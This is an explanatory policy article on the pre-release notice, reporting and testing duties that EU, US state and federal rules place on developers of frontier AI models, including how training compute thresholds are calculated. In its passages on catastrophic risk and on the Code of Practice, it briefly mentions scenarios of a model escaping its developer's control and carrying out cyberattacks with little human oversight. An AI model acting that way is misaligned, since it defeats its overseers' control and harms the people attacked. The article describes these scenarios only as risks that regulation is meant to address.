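# Notice, reporting and review duties before the release of highly capable AI models

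## What these duties are and where they came from

Developers of the most capable AI models must give governments and the public certain information about a model on or before the day they release it. Depending on the place, a developer may have to tell a regulator that the model exists, publish a report on its risks, open it to outside testers or register it. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have written such duties into law since 2024, and the US federal government runs a voluntary scheme. Most of the duties concern disclosure, and few let anyone stop a release.

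### Notice, report, access and approval

Public debate often treats four different duties as if they were the same, although they give the recipient very different powers. To show the differences, this section uses an invented example release, in which a company with $900 million in annual revenue trains a model for 90 days from 1 February 2027 and releases it on 1 August 2027.

In a notice, a company tells a named recipient that a model exists, has crossed a threshold or is about to be released. The company might write to the European Commission in February 2027 that its training run will pass the EU's size threshold. The Commission could then put the model on its list, prepare staff and ask questions, but it would learn little from the letter about how dangerous the model is. Notices can include much more. *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (2025)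 lists the expected start and end dates of training, the expected computing power and capability level, a description of the training data (including how much biological sequence data it contains), and the location and ownership of the computing cluster. A company knows most of this before training begins, so a government could have it months before there is a model to test.

A report describes what the developer has learned about the model and done about the risks. On 1 August 2027 the company would post a report on its website describing the model's abilities and limits and summarizing the company's risk assessments. Anyone can then compare the report with the company's earlier promises, and a state attorney general can pursue the company over a false statement in it. Some reports go only to a regulator, which, like the public, relies on the developer's own account.

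Pre-release access lets outsiders assess a model for themselves. The company might open the model on 2 July 2027 to testers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department body that tests AI models. The testers can try to make it write malware or help with a weapon, and they may find things the company missed or left out. Access alone does not let them delay the launch.

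Approval is permission that the company must have before it can lawfully release the model. The company would apply for a licence and could not launch on 1 August without one. The recipient can refuse, delay or set conditions, as drug regulators do with new medicines. Neither the EU nor any US state requires approval for a general-purpose AI model. China's registration of public AI services comes closest.

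The clearest case of access without approval is Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, under which developers may give the federal government a model up to 30 days before they share it with other partners. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". In practice, the difference between access and approval can shrink. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to force two Anthropic models out of public use, and two weeks after that OpenAI limited the launch of its GPT-5.6 to selected partners at the government's request. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the Center for American Progress, concludes that the scheme is voluntary in name only. The Center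 is a liberal think tank critical of the administration, but OpenAI's own announcement confirms the government's request.

### Why governments ask before release

A developer has the training records, the test results and the people who built the model, while a government that waits for the launch starts with none of these. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment study of California's law, Singer and colleagues (2026) call this an "evidence dilemma" because a government that regulates early may lock in rules that do not work, while one that waits may leave the public exposed. Compulsory disclosure lets governments gather evidence before they settle the harder questions. The company designs its own safety practices and discloses the evidence behind them, and public bodies check its claims.

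That argument explains why governments want information, but not why they need it before release. The case for having it earlier is that some harms cannot be undone. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, anyone can copy them and no order can recall the copies. A person who has learned from a model how to make a pathogen keeps that knowledge. The case is weaker for a model that stays on the developer's own servers, because the developer can withdraw it, as Anthropic had to do in June 2026. But withdrawing a model does not undo what users have already done with it. Singer and colleagues note that models have already found and exploited previously unknown software flaws, and an attacker needs only a short time to use one.

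Publishing a detailed account of a dangerous capability can help attackers, and describing training methods can help competitors. Most regimes therefore let developers redact what they publish, so the public has to trust that they have removed only what they should.

### Thresholds, risks and recipients

Most of the rules use training compute to determine which models they cover. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic steps used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). US state laws define a frontier model as a very capable general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. EU law presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is a systemic-risk model, the class with the heaviest duties.

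The tenfold difference between the thresholds greatly affects who the rules cover. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine frameworks by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), cites May 2026 estimates by the research group Epoch AI of three models above 10^26 FLOP and around fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. Developers seldom publish their models' training compute, so the true counts are probably higher.

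The state laws also limit the dangers a developer has to address to catastrophic risks. They define these as risks that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition is based on scenarios involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks or serious crimes that a model commits with little human control; and a model that escapes its developer's control. EU rules also cover large-scale manipulation and harm to fundamental rights.

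A frontier AI framework is the developer's written account of how it identifies, measures and limits catastrophic risks across all its frontier models. The report at release covers one model, and a reader needs the framework to tell whether the developer followed its own method.

In Europe these documents go to the AI Office, the body within the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The United States has no federal body with similar powers. CAISI, which until 2025 was the US AI Safety Institute, tests models under voluntary agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Developers owe their binding duties to the states. In California, for instance, they report to the Office of Emergency Services, and the attorney general can sue them.

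### From pledges to law

The duty to publish a report when a model is released began as a voluntary commitment. In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made a set of voluntary commitments to the White House, according to *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023), a notice from the US privacy group EPIC. The text of the commitments, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), has eight points. The companies agreed to have their own staff and outside experts red-team their models, which means attacking them to find dangerous behaviour. They also agreed to work toward sharing information about dangerous capabilities with governments and one another, and to publish a report with every significant new public release. The report would include the safety evaluations, the model's important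 limitations and the results of adversarial tests.

Commitments about particular models applied only to models more powerful overall than any then on the market, which excluded GPT-4 and Claude 2. The text set no deadline for a report and no penalty for failing to produce one. The companies intended the commitments to last until regulation on substantially the same issues came into force.

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, made part of this compulsory. Section 4.2 relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. It directed the Commerce Department to require information from any company that was developing, or showed an intent to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". The order defined this as a model with broad training data, at least tens of billions of parameters and uses across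 many contexts that performed well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health (Federal Register, 2023). A model that met these criteria was covered even if it had safeguards to stop users from reaching the dangerous abilities.

Companies had to report their current and planned training and how they protected it, who owned and held the model weights, and how the model had done in red-team tests. Until Commerce defined better technical conditions, the duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if trained mainly on biological sequence data. Anyone with a computing cluster theoretically capable of 10^20 operations per second also had to report the cluster, its location and its total computing power. At that speed, a cluster would reach 10^26 operations in about eleven and a half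 days, so the government would know about machines capable of a reportable training run as well as the runs themselves. These were all notice and reporting duties, and section 4.2 gave the government no access to the models and no power to stop them.

The order lasted less than fifteen months. President Trump rescinded it on 20 January 2025 through Executive Order 14148, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. CSIS reports that most of the state bills that followed used the order's threshold of 10^26 FLOP as their reference point.

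While the order was still in force, companies made a second, more specific round of promises. On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 organisations had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The signatories included the large US developers, Samsung and Naver from South Korea, G42 from the United Arab Emirates and Zhipu.ai from China. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), reproduced by the policy archive AGORA, is the origin of the frontier AI framework in its present form. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025. The framework would set thresholds at which a severe risk became intolerable, and the company would not develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below them. Companies would also share with their home governments, "as appropriate",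 details too sensitive to publish.

This goes further than most later laws because it includes a promise not to release. But each company chose its own thresholds and judged for itself whether a model had crossed them, and companies have a poor record of keeping such promises. CSIS cites a tracker of the Seoul commitments that gave Anthropic a B– and every other leading developer it graded a C or worse. Four developers had also agreed at the 2023 Bletchley Park summit to open their models to testing before deployment. By late April 2024, three of them had yet to give Britain's AI Safety Institute the promised access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024).

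California's legislature tried to replace promises with heavy obligations in SB 1047, a bill covering models that took more than 10^26 operations and at least $100 million of computing to train, along with some expensive modified versions. Developers would have needed safeguards against catastrophic harm and the ability to shut a model down completely, and they would have had 72 hours to report an incident. The bill would also have placed duties on auditors and companies that rent out computing power, and created a state Board of Frontier Models to oversee the field.

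Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected mainly to regulating models by size. He wrote that a rule for only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", when smaller, specialised models might prove equally dangerous or worse. He agreed with the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. Wiener replied in a statement from his office that voluntary commitments "are not enforceable and rarely work out well for the public".

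Newsom's objection is fair, because compute is only a rough guide to what a model can do, but it seems unlikely to have decided the matter. SB 53, which he signed a year later, uses the same 10^26 FLOP threshold and reserves its fullest duties for developers with more than $500 million in revenue, so it relies even more on size. The difference is that SB 53 imposes a lighter burden. It has no shutdown requirement or duties for computing providers, and it mainly requires developers to publish what they do about catastrophic risk and to report incidents.

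New York's RAISE Act followed in December 2025 and Illinois's SB 315 in 2026. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three state laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting; Illinois also requires an outside audit. The EU had adopted its AI Act in 2024, and its duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. CSIS finds that the most demanding state proposals failed while those close to existing industry practice passed. In 2023 and 2024, leading companies had therefore already said they would do much of what the laws require. The laws add a penalty for companies that don't do it.

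The US federal government has so far relied on pledges. In September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" that centres on independent audits and internal controls (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). President Trump told reporters, "They're going to be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). The same month, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a negotiating draft that would let the federal government block unsafe models and override state AI laws (preemption). The table leaves this draft out.

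| Regime | Recipient | Timing | Can release be blocked? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | AI Office | Notice within two weeks of the developer knowing that a model will cross the threshold; Model Report (the safety document under the EU's Code of Practice) at release | No approval step, but the Commission can restrict or withdraw a model |
| California, SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | The public; Office of Emergency Services | Report by the day of release | No |
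| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | The public; state authorities | Report by the day of release | No |
| Illinois, SB 315 (enacted 2026) | The public; state authorities; an outside auditor | Report at release, with a separate audit duty | No |
| US Executive Order 14409 (voluntary) | Federal government | Access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive the model | Not under the order; the Commerce Department has used export controls |
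| China, rules on generative AI services | Cyberspace Administration of China | Assessment and filing before a service opens to the public | Yes, in practice |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act (in force since January 2026) | Ministry of Science and ICT | Safety filing once training compute passes the threshold | No approval step |

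## Working out whether a model, a developer and a release are covered

Whether a developer owes any of these duties depends on the model, the developer and what it does with the model. In the example release, a US company trains a model with 800 billion active parameters on 60 trillion tokens. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and the active ones are those it uses to process a given token. A token is a chunk of text, on average slightly shorter than a word. Training runs at an even pace for 90 days, from 1 February to 1 May 2027, and the company launches the model in the United States and Europe in August. Its revenue in 2026 was $900 million.

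### Measuring training compute

A large model is covered only if it is also general enough. California's SB 53, whose text appears in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), applies to a "foundation model", one that was trained on a broad data set, produces general output and can be adapted to a wide range of tasks. New York and Illinois use the same definition. For the EU, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. A model that meets both conditions but can do only a narrow range of tasks, such as transcribing speech, does not count as general-purpose. The Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines, although they do not bind developers and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what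 the AI Act means.

The example model is a general chatbot, so the next step is to estimate its compute. For large language models the guidelines give the approximation C ≈ 6 × P × D, where P is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 6 comes from the arithmetic of training: processing a token takes about two operations per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. For the example model:

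6 × (8 × 10^11) × (6 × 10^13) ≈ 2.9 × 10^26 FLOP

The guidelines give this formula for dense models, which use every parameter on every token. Many large models use only a fraction of their parameters on each token, and for those models, counting only the active parameters gives a better estimate of the computation performed.

Spread over 90 days, the total is 3.2 × 10^24 FLOP a day. The run passes the EU's threshold of 10^25 on day 4 (4 February) and the states' threshold of 10^26 on day 32 (4 March). The company should be able to predict both dates, because it has to book its computing long in advance. Under the guidelines, providers are to estimate the total before the main training run starts. California and New York count a company as a frontier developer once it has begun training and intends to use more than 10^26 operations, so this company becomes one on 1 February, 31 days before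 its model passes that threshold.

A developer can also estimate compute from its hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they run, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieve. The guidelines' worked example uses Nvidia H100 chips with a peak of 989 trillion operations per second, running at half that speed. At that rate, the example run needs about 75,000 chips for the full 90 days. Someone outside the company who knew the size of the cluster could use this method to roughly check the company's figure.

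The European Commission accepts estimates that are accurate to within 30%. For the example model, that range is 2.0 to 3.7 × 10^26, which is above both thresholds. The margin matters more for a developer whose best estimate is 8 × 10^24, because the true figure could be just over 10^25. The state laws don't specify an estimation method or a margin of error.

### What goes into the total

Developers use computing for more than the main training run, and the rules differ in how clearly they specify what to count. All three state laws count the original run plus later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications. The more detailed EU guidelines count any computing that contributes to the model's abilities, such as generating private synthetic data, even if the developer discards most of that data. They exclude safety testing, failed experiments and the training of separate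 models that score the main model's answers.

Reinforcement learning after the main training run can push a model over a compute threshold. The model generates many attempts at a task, and training strengthens the behaviour behind the successful ones. Generating a token takes roughly two operations per parameter, and training on it takes six. A developer that counts only the training operations will therefore report a quarter less compute than one that counts both. The state laws refer to "computing for" reinforcement learning, which most naturally includes generation, but they do not settle whether generation counts.

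Distillation, in which a small model (the student) learns from the output of a larger one (the teacher), has the opposite effect. The EU guidelines exclude the computing used to train the teacher but count the computing used to generate the student's training data, unless that data is publicly accessible. State law doesn't mention either kind of computing.

The table applies these rules to the example model and some variants. A different company makes the two students.

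| Model | Computing that counts | Above the EU's 10^25? | Above the states' 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example model, main run only | 2.9 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |
| Version with 250 billion active parameters, same data | 9.0 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| The same version after reinforcement learning on 6 trillion tokens | 1.02 × 10^26, or 9.9 × 10^25 without generation | Yes | Only if generation counts |
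| Student with 40 billion parameters, trained on 20 trillion tokens written by the example model | 3.7 × 10^25, of which 3.2 × 10^25 is the teacher's writing | Yes | No |
| The same student, with 2 trillion tokens from the example model and 18 trillion from the web | 8.0 × 10^24 | No | No |

The last model is below both thresholds, even though it may have learned a good deal from a model trained with 36 times as much computing. The student above it would also fall below the EU's threshold if its developer published the training data. The EU's position is less clear when one company makes both teacher and student, because the guidelines treat a provider's later work on a model as part of the same model and mention distillation as one reason models are hard to tell apart.

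### Rebutting the EU presumption

Under the AI Act, a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The provider can contest this presumption when it notifies the Commission, but it must supply evidence of what the model can do or will be able to do, such as actual or forecast benchmark scores. The Commission also strongly advises the provider to describe the model's architecture, size, data and training methods.

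The burden of proof is on the provider, whose arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question. Safeguards do not help the provider's case, because the European Commission considers that a model with good safeguards still poses systemic risks and needs those safeguards. The provider's duties continue while it waits for the Commission's answer. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the model is no longer classed as posing systemic risk from the day the provider is told of the decision, but the provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially.

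The example company would have little chance. Its model is 29 times over the threshold, and the Commission considers how far a model exceeds it. A model at 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP has a better chance, which should improve with time because the guidelines say that "most advanced" does not refer to a fixed level. As the best models improve, more models will be above 10^25 FLOP without being close to the best.

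The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. It may act on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientific experts. The provider can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

### Definitions based on capability

Two US federal definitions do not use compute. One is in the unpublished framework for the voluntary early-access scheme under Executive Order 14409. According to Axios' *Scoop*, the framework covers only closed-source models that have state-of-the-art abilities and pose risks to national security. Axios' sources said that it does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". Many companies with less advanced systems will probably be left out. The example company could not tell from this definition whether its model qualifies and would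 have to ask.

S.5061, Senator Mark Warner's July 2026 bill to make early access compulsory, has a fuller definition. It covers any model, or system combining several models, that performs very well at tasks that could seriously endanger national security, the economy, or public health or safety, or that "could be modified" to do so. The wording is close to the definition of a dual-use foundation model in President Biden's 2023 order, which used a compute threshold until the Commerce Department wrote a replacement. Under S.5061, a new Artificial Intelligence Risk Board at the National Institute of Standards and Technology would instead write the tests and revise them periodically.

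The law firm King & Spalding notes in *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026) that the bill has no process for resolving disagreements over test results, and considers it unlikely to pass in its current form before this Congress ends. The bill's phrase "could be modified" may cause more trouble than the lack of such a process. Anyone can retrain a model whose weights are public, so a developer of open models would have to predict what other people might do with them.

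### Which companies the rules cover

The state laws define a large frontier developer as a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year. For a release in August 2027, that year is 2026, so the example company, with $900 million, is a large frontier developer.

An affiliate is any person that controls the developer, is under its control or shares a controlling owner with it, directly or through intermediaries. If the example company had earned only $50 million but belonged to a group earning $10 billion, it would still count as large. A cloud provider with a big minority stake is harder to classify, because the definition depends on control and sets no minimum percentage of shares.

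The laws also cover smaller frontier developers, which must publish a basic report at release, report critical safety incidents and avoid false statements about catastrophic risk. SB 53 adds duties for developers above its revenue threshold, such as publishing a frontier AI framework and summarizing risk assessments, although CSIS describes the statute as covering only those developers' models.

Revenue is a poor measure of whether a company can build a dangerous model. The example run uses about 162 million chip-hours, which would cost $324 million at an assumed $2 an hour. A start-up could pay for that with investors' money and have no revenue. A company could also grow its revenue from $400 million in 2026 to $2 billion in 2027 and remain outside the large class until January 2028. The revenue threshold protects small companies from paperwork, but very few of them can afford a run of 10^26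 operations.

The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would exempt more developers. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a company would need more than $50 million in revenue to count as a frontier developer of any kind. The start-up with no revenue would therefore have no duties under the draft's frontier rules, whatever models it had trained.

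The EU's duties apply regardless of a company's revenue. They fall on the provider, which is whoever develops a model, or has someone else develop it, and puts it on the EU market under their own name. A website that only hosts someone else's model is not a provider. Providers may be based anywhere, but one outside the EU must appoint a representative in the EU before putting a model on the market there.

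Location also matters in the United States, but a chatbot open to customers across the country will meet the tests in New York, California and Illinois. New York's law covers models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state, according to the amended text in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). The law exempts academic research at accredited colleges and universities in the state. California and Illinois set no minimum level of in-state activity, according to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). All three laws will be in force by August 2027, although Illinois's framework and audit duties begin only in January 2028.

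Companies that build on other people's models are mostly outside the state laws. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a law firm's guide, says companies that only use, host, license or build applications on others' models are not frontier developers in New York. It is less clear whether a company that retrains an open model is covered. The retrained model's compute total includes the original training run, so the model could count as a frontier model. But California and New York also require that the developer itself has used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 operations, which should exclude a company that made a modest change. Illinois words this condition more loosely.

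### What counts as a release

#### Limited previews

Under the state laws, a transparency report is due when a developer "deploys" a model, which means making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. Deployment does not include giving the model to a third party whose primary purpose is to develop or evaluate it. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the enacted text of SB 315, adds "researching" to that exception. Using a model only inside the company is also not deployment, but it can trigger separate duties.

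Suppose the example company lets government testers try the model on 2 July 2027, then opens it to 20 business customers on 15 July to start building products. The testers' evaluation does not count as deployment, but the customers' use does, so the report is due by 15 July, more than two weeks before the public launch. Calling the preview a "beta" and asking for feedback would probably not change this, because the customers' main purpose would still be to use the model. The laws set no minimum number of users and do not require that anyone pay.

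The EU's equivalent event is "placing on the market", which means the first supply of a model for distribution or use in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, whether paid or free. This includes offering the model through a programming interface, a chatbot, an app or a download, or copying it onto a single customer's servers. If one of the 20 preview customers is in Germany, the company probably placed the model on the market on 15 July.

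EU rules may cover a developer even if it keeps European customers out of the preview. If an American customer builds the model into a product and sells it in the EU, the European Commission treats the model as placed on the EU market and the developer as its provider. If the developer has clearly excluded use in the EU, the customer becomes the provider instead. A developer that wants to launch later in Europe therefore needs to put the exclusion in its contracts.

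#### Open weights

Publishing a model's weights counts as deployment under all three state laws because it lets anyone use, copy and modify the model. None of these laws has an exception for open models. The EU treats uploading a model to a public repository as placing it on the market. It exempts free and open-source models from some paperwork, unless they are systemic-risk models. The example company would not get an exemption by publishing its model's weights on 1 August.

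Axios reports that the federal early-access framework excludes open models and does not restrict them after release. An open model with the same abilities as a covered closed model would therefore not undergo the federal review, even though its developer could not withdraw it once it was released.

#### New versions and fine-tuned models

State law requires a new report for a "substantially modified version" of a frontier model but does not define the phrase. Instead, a large developer must explain in its framework how it decides whether a change is substantial. If the example company uses more reinforcement learning in November 2027 to make the model better at hacking, its framework is the first place to check whether a second report is due. A developer could set the threshold too high, and smaller frontier developers do not need a framework, so they may have no written standard. The draft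 Great American AI Act would let the Commerce Department write the criteria, according to the Future of Privacy Forum.

In the EU, this question mostly doesn't arise for the original developer. A model's lifecycle begins with its main training run, and it remains the same model whatever the provider does to it afterwards. The November update would not be a new model, but the provider would have to keep its documentation up to date and continue assessing the risks.

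The EU has a different rule for other companies that modify the model. Under the guidelines, such a company counts as the provider of a new model if its changes use more than a third of the original training compute. For the example model, a third is 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP, equivalent to training all the active parameters on another 20 trillion tokens. Ordinary fine-tuning uses a tiny fraction of that. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that those who modify a model become providers only in exceptional circumstances.

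The threshold is far lower for a company that does not know the original model's training compute and cannot estimate it. For a systemic-risk model, the threshold is then a third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^24. The company would reach this on the example model after training on roughly 700 billion tokens, which is still a lot but within reach of many more companies. A developer that keeps its compute secret can therefore leave its customers with duties they would not otherwise have.

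Anyone whose modification crosses the threshold takes on the systemic-risk duties for the modified model, including notifying the Commission. Their general duties, such as technical documentation, cover only the modification. The Commission concedes that few modifications are large enough today and calls the rule primarily forward-looking. Companies have argued that the distinctions about modification and systemic risk remain hard to interpret in practice, according to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*.

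### Should the law measure compute or capability?

The main advantage of a compute threshold is that a developer can apply it before the model exists. The example company knows in January 2027 that its run will pass both thresholds, so it can prepare its notices and reports while the model trains. No capability test can make it certain that early that the model will be covered. Compute also combines the size of a model and the amount of training data into one number that a company can calculate from its own records.

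SB 53 provides useful criteria for judging the alternatives. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must review the law's definitions every year and favour ones that developers can apply before training, that are simple and that outsiders can verify. Compute meets the first two criteria well but the third poorly. CSIS reports that in May 2026 Epoch AI placed three models above 10^26 FLOP: Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5. None came from Anthropic, whose Mythos model had alarmed the White House a month earlier with its ability to find software flaws. CSIS infers that the state laws would in practice cover only xAI and OpenAI. It seems more likely that other developers had not disclosed enough for Epoch to place their models.

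The strongest argument against using compute as the test is that developers keep finding ways to reach the same level of ability with less of it. If the computing needed for a given level of ability halved every year, a developer could match the example model with less than 10^26 FLOP after about 19 months and with less than 10^25 after about five years. The later model would be just as dangerous, but neither threshold would cover it unless a regulator lowered one. Distillation can bring an equally capable model below the thresholds sooner.

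An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act covered distilled models that cost at least $5 million in computing, probably because of the Chinese company DeepSeek's cheap and capable R1 model. Legislators dropped the clause, and CSIS suggests they saw the problem with naming one technique, since developers could find other ways to make small models powerful. Michigan's pending H.B. 4668 would apply to models that cost more than $5 million in computing, whatever the technique, if their developer had spent over $100 million on models in the past year. A newcomer that had spent less would not be covered, even if it released the same model as a larger developer that was.

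The laws also leave a gap for specialised models, which Governor Newsom raised as a concern when he vetoed SB 1047. A model trained only on biological data might help design a pathogen, but it would probably not count as a foundation model under state law or a general-purpose model in the EU, however much compute was used to train it. The 2023 federal order set a lower compute threshold for such models, which the state laws did not adopt.

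A capability test measures dangerous abilities directly, so it can cover a small, distilled or specialised model as easily as a large one. But it needs a finished or nearly finished model, someone to run the tests and agreement on what score is dangerous. The tests also change, so a model that a company had already cleared could later be covered. A definition based on capability can also give little guidance. Under the federal framework, for example, Axios notes that the executive order keeps its process for benchmarking cyber abilities classified. "State-of-the-art" is also a moving standard, so a model that could help attack a power grid might stop being covered when a rival releases a better one, even though it is still as dangerous.

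Compute is the better trigger for early notice, because a notice takes the developer little work and is most useful before training ends. It is a weaker basis for deciding which models need outside testing, where a mistake can leave a dangerous model unexamined. The EU's mix of compute and case-by-case judgment is the most sensible design so far. A model above 10^25 FLOP is covered automatically, but its provider can argue that it should not be, and the Commission can add smaller models that should be. Adding smaller models is the weak point, because their developers send no notice and the Commission has to find the models itself. An early version of SB 53 would have had California's attorney general propose ways to deal with dangerous smaller developers, subject to new legislation, but lawmakers dropped that provision.

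The thresholds may change before the example release. The Commission can adjust the EU's threshold without a new act of parliament, and LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reports that an internal note listed a review of it among the priorities for 2026. New legislation on the criteria for systemic risk was a lower priority in the same note, but the Commission can already designate a small, dangerous model under the criteria in the AI Act.

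## Notifying the European Commission and filing a Model Report

The EU's AI Act requires a developer whose model will pass the EU's threshold to notify the European Commission, usually around the time training starts. The EU also has a voluntary Code of Practice, which companies can follow to show that they meet the Act's broader safety duties. A developer that has signed the Code must also give the AI Office a long safety document, the Model Report, by the day it releases the model.

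### The Article 52 notice

The European Commission's *Article 52* requires a provider to notify the Commission "without delay", and at most two weeks after its model meets the threshold or "it becomes known that it will be met". The two weeks usually run from the compute estimate that the Commission expects before the main training run.

The example company starts training on 1 February 2027, so it should have its estimate by 31 January and must send the notice by 14 February, the latest defensible date. If it worked out the total when it booked its chips on, say, 4 January, the notice is due by 18 January, before training begins. The company cannot count the two weeks from 4 February, when the model passes 10^25 FLOP, because it already knew the model would pass that threshold. A provider that expects to stay below the threshold has to keep tracking its compute during and after training,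 and notify if the forecast changes.

The notice can fit on one page. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, it should give the compute total to two significant figures (here 2.9 × 10^26 FLOP) and explain how the provider estimated it, including any approximations. Under the same guidelines, providers file the notice and most later documents through a secure platform called EU SEND. If a provider contests the classification and the Commission intends to reject its arguments, the Commission must first send a draft decision so that the provider can respond.

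If the Commission discovers a model above the threshold that its provider has not reported, it can designate the model. The provider's duties then run from the day the model met the threshold, which may be months before the designation, and the provider may face a fine for failing to notify. When the Commission designates a model below the threshold because of its capabilities, the duties start only when the provider learns of the decision.

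The Commission must also publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. Article 52 sets no deadline for adding a model, so the public may not learn of a model from the list before its release. The Digital Omnibus on AI, the EU's 2026 package of amendments to the Act, did not change the Article 52 procedure. The Commission's text of the Act, consolidated to 27 July 2026, marks amended passages and shows none in Article 52.

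### What Articles 53 and 55 require

Article 53 applies to every general-purpose model, with some exemptions for open-source ones. According to the European Commission's FAQ, the provider must keep technical documentation on the model's architecture, training, data, computing and energy use, and give it to the AI Office on request. The provider must also give separate documentation to companies that build products on the model, even if they don't ask for it. Finally, it must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the content it used for training.

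Article 55 adds four duties for systemic-risk models:

- evaluate the model, which includes attacking it to find dangerous behaviour
- assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level
- track and report serious incidents
- protect the model and the hardware it runs on from theft and attack

Article 55 states these duties broadly. It requires a provider to use state-of-the-art tools, for example, but does not specify which tests to run, whether outsiders should run them or what the AI Office must be shown. The Code fills in those details. Thirteen independent experts drafted it, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025), and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025, ten weeks later than planned. Two of its chapters cover transparency and copyright under Article 53. The third chapter, on safety and security, covers Article 55 and includes the Model Report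 requirement (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, 2025).

### The framework comes first

A signatory starts by writing a Safety and Security Framework, the European version of the frontier AI framework. It must cover at least four risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of control over a model
- large-scale cyberattacks
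- manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers

The company also has to look for other systemic risks, for instance to public health or fundamental rights.

For each of the four, the company defines measurable levels of capability, called tiers, and at least one tier must be higher than the model has reached. The example company might set a cyber tier at the point where a model can break into a well-defended network without human help. In the framework, the company then explains what safeguards it would need at that tier and when it expects one of its models to get there. It must also disclose whether governments or other outsiders have any influence over its decision to release.

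Signatories promise to go ahead with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable by these criteria. They must leave a safety margin, because tests can underestimate a model and users can get around safeguards. If the risks are too high, the company must hold the model back, restrict it or withdraw it, then add safeguards and assess it again. Each company writes its own criteria, as under the Seoul commitments, but under the Code it must also justify them to a regulator.

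### What a Model Report contains

The Model Report shows how the company applied its framework to one model. It opens by describing the model, how the company trained it, how people are likely to use it and how its versions differ. This description also specifies how the company wants the model to behave: the principles it should follow, which principles take priority, the topics on which it should refuse, and the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a user types anything).

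A reader can check the specification against other evidence. A company's advertisements, framework and evaluations can all reveal intended behaviour that the specification leaves out, according to *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a policy brief from the AI governance research group GovAI. If the example company sold its model as a tool for testing network security but specified nothing about hacking, the AI Office would have good reason to ask why.

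The risk analysis is the longest part of the Model Report. For each risk, the company describes how the harm could occur and estimates its probability and severity. It compares the risk when safeguards are in place with what the model can do when testers draw out its full abilities. The company must include all evaluation results that bear on the risks and explain how it ran and scored the tests. Where a comparison makes sense, it must also explain how people perform on the same tasks.

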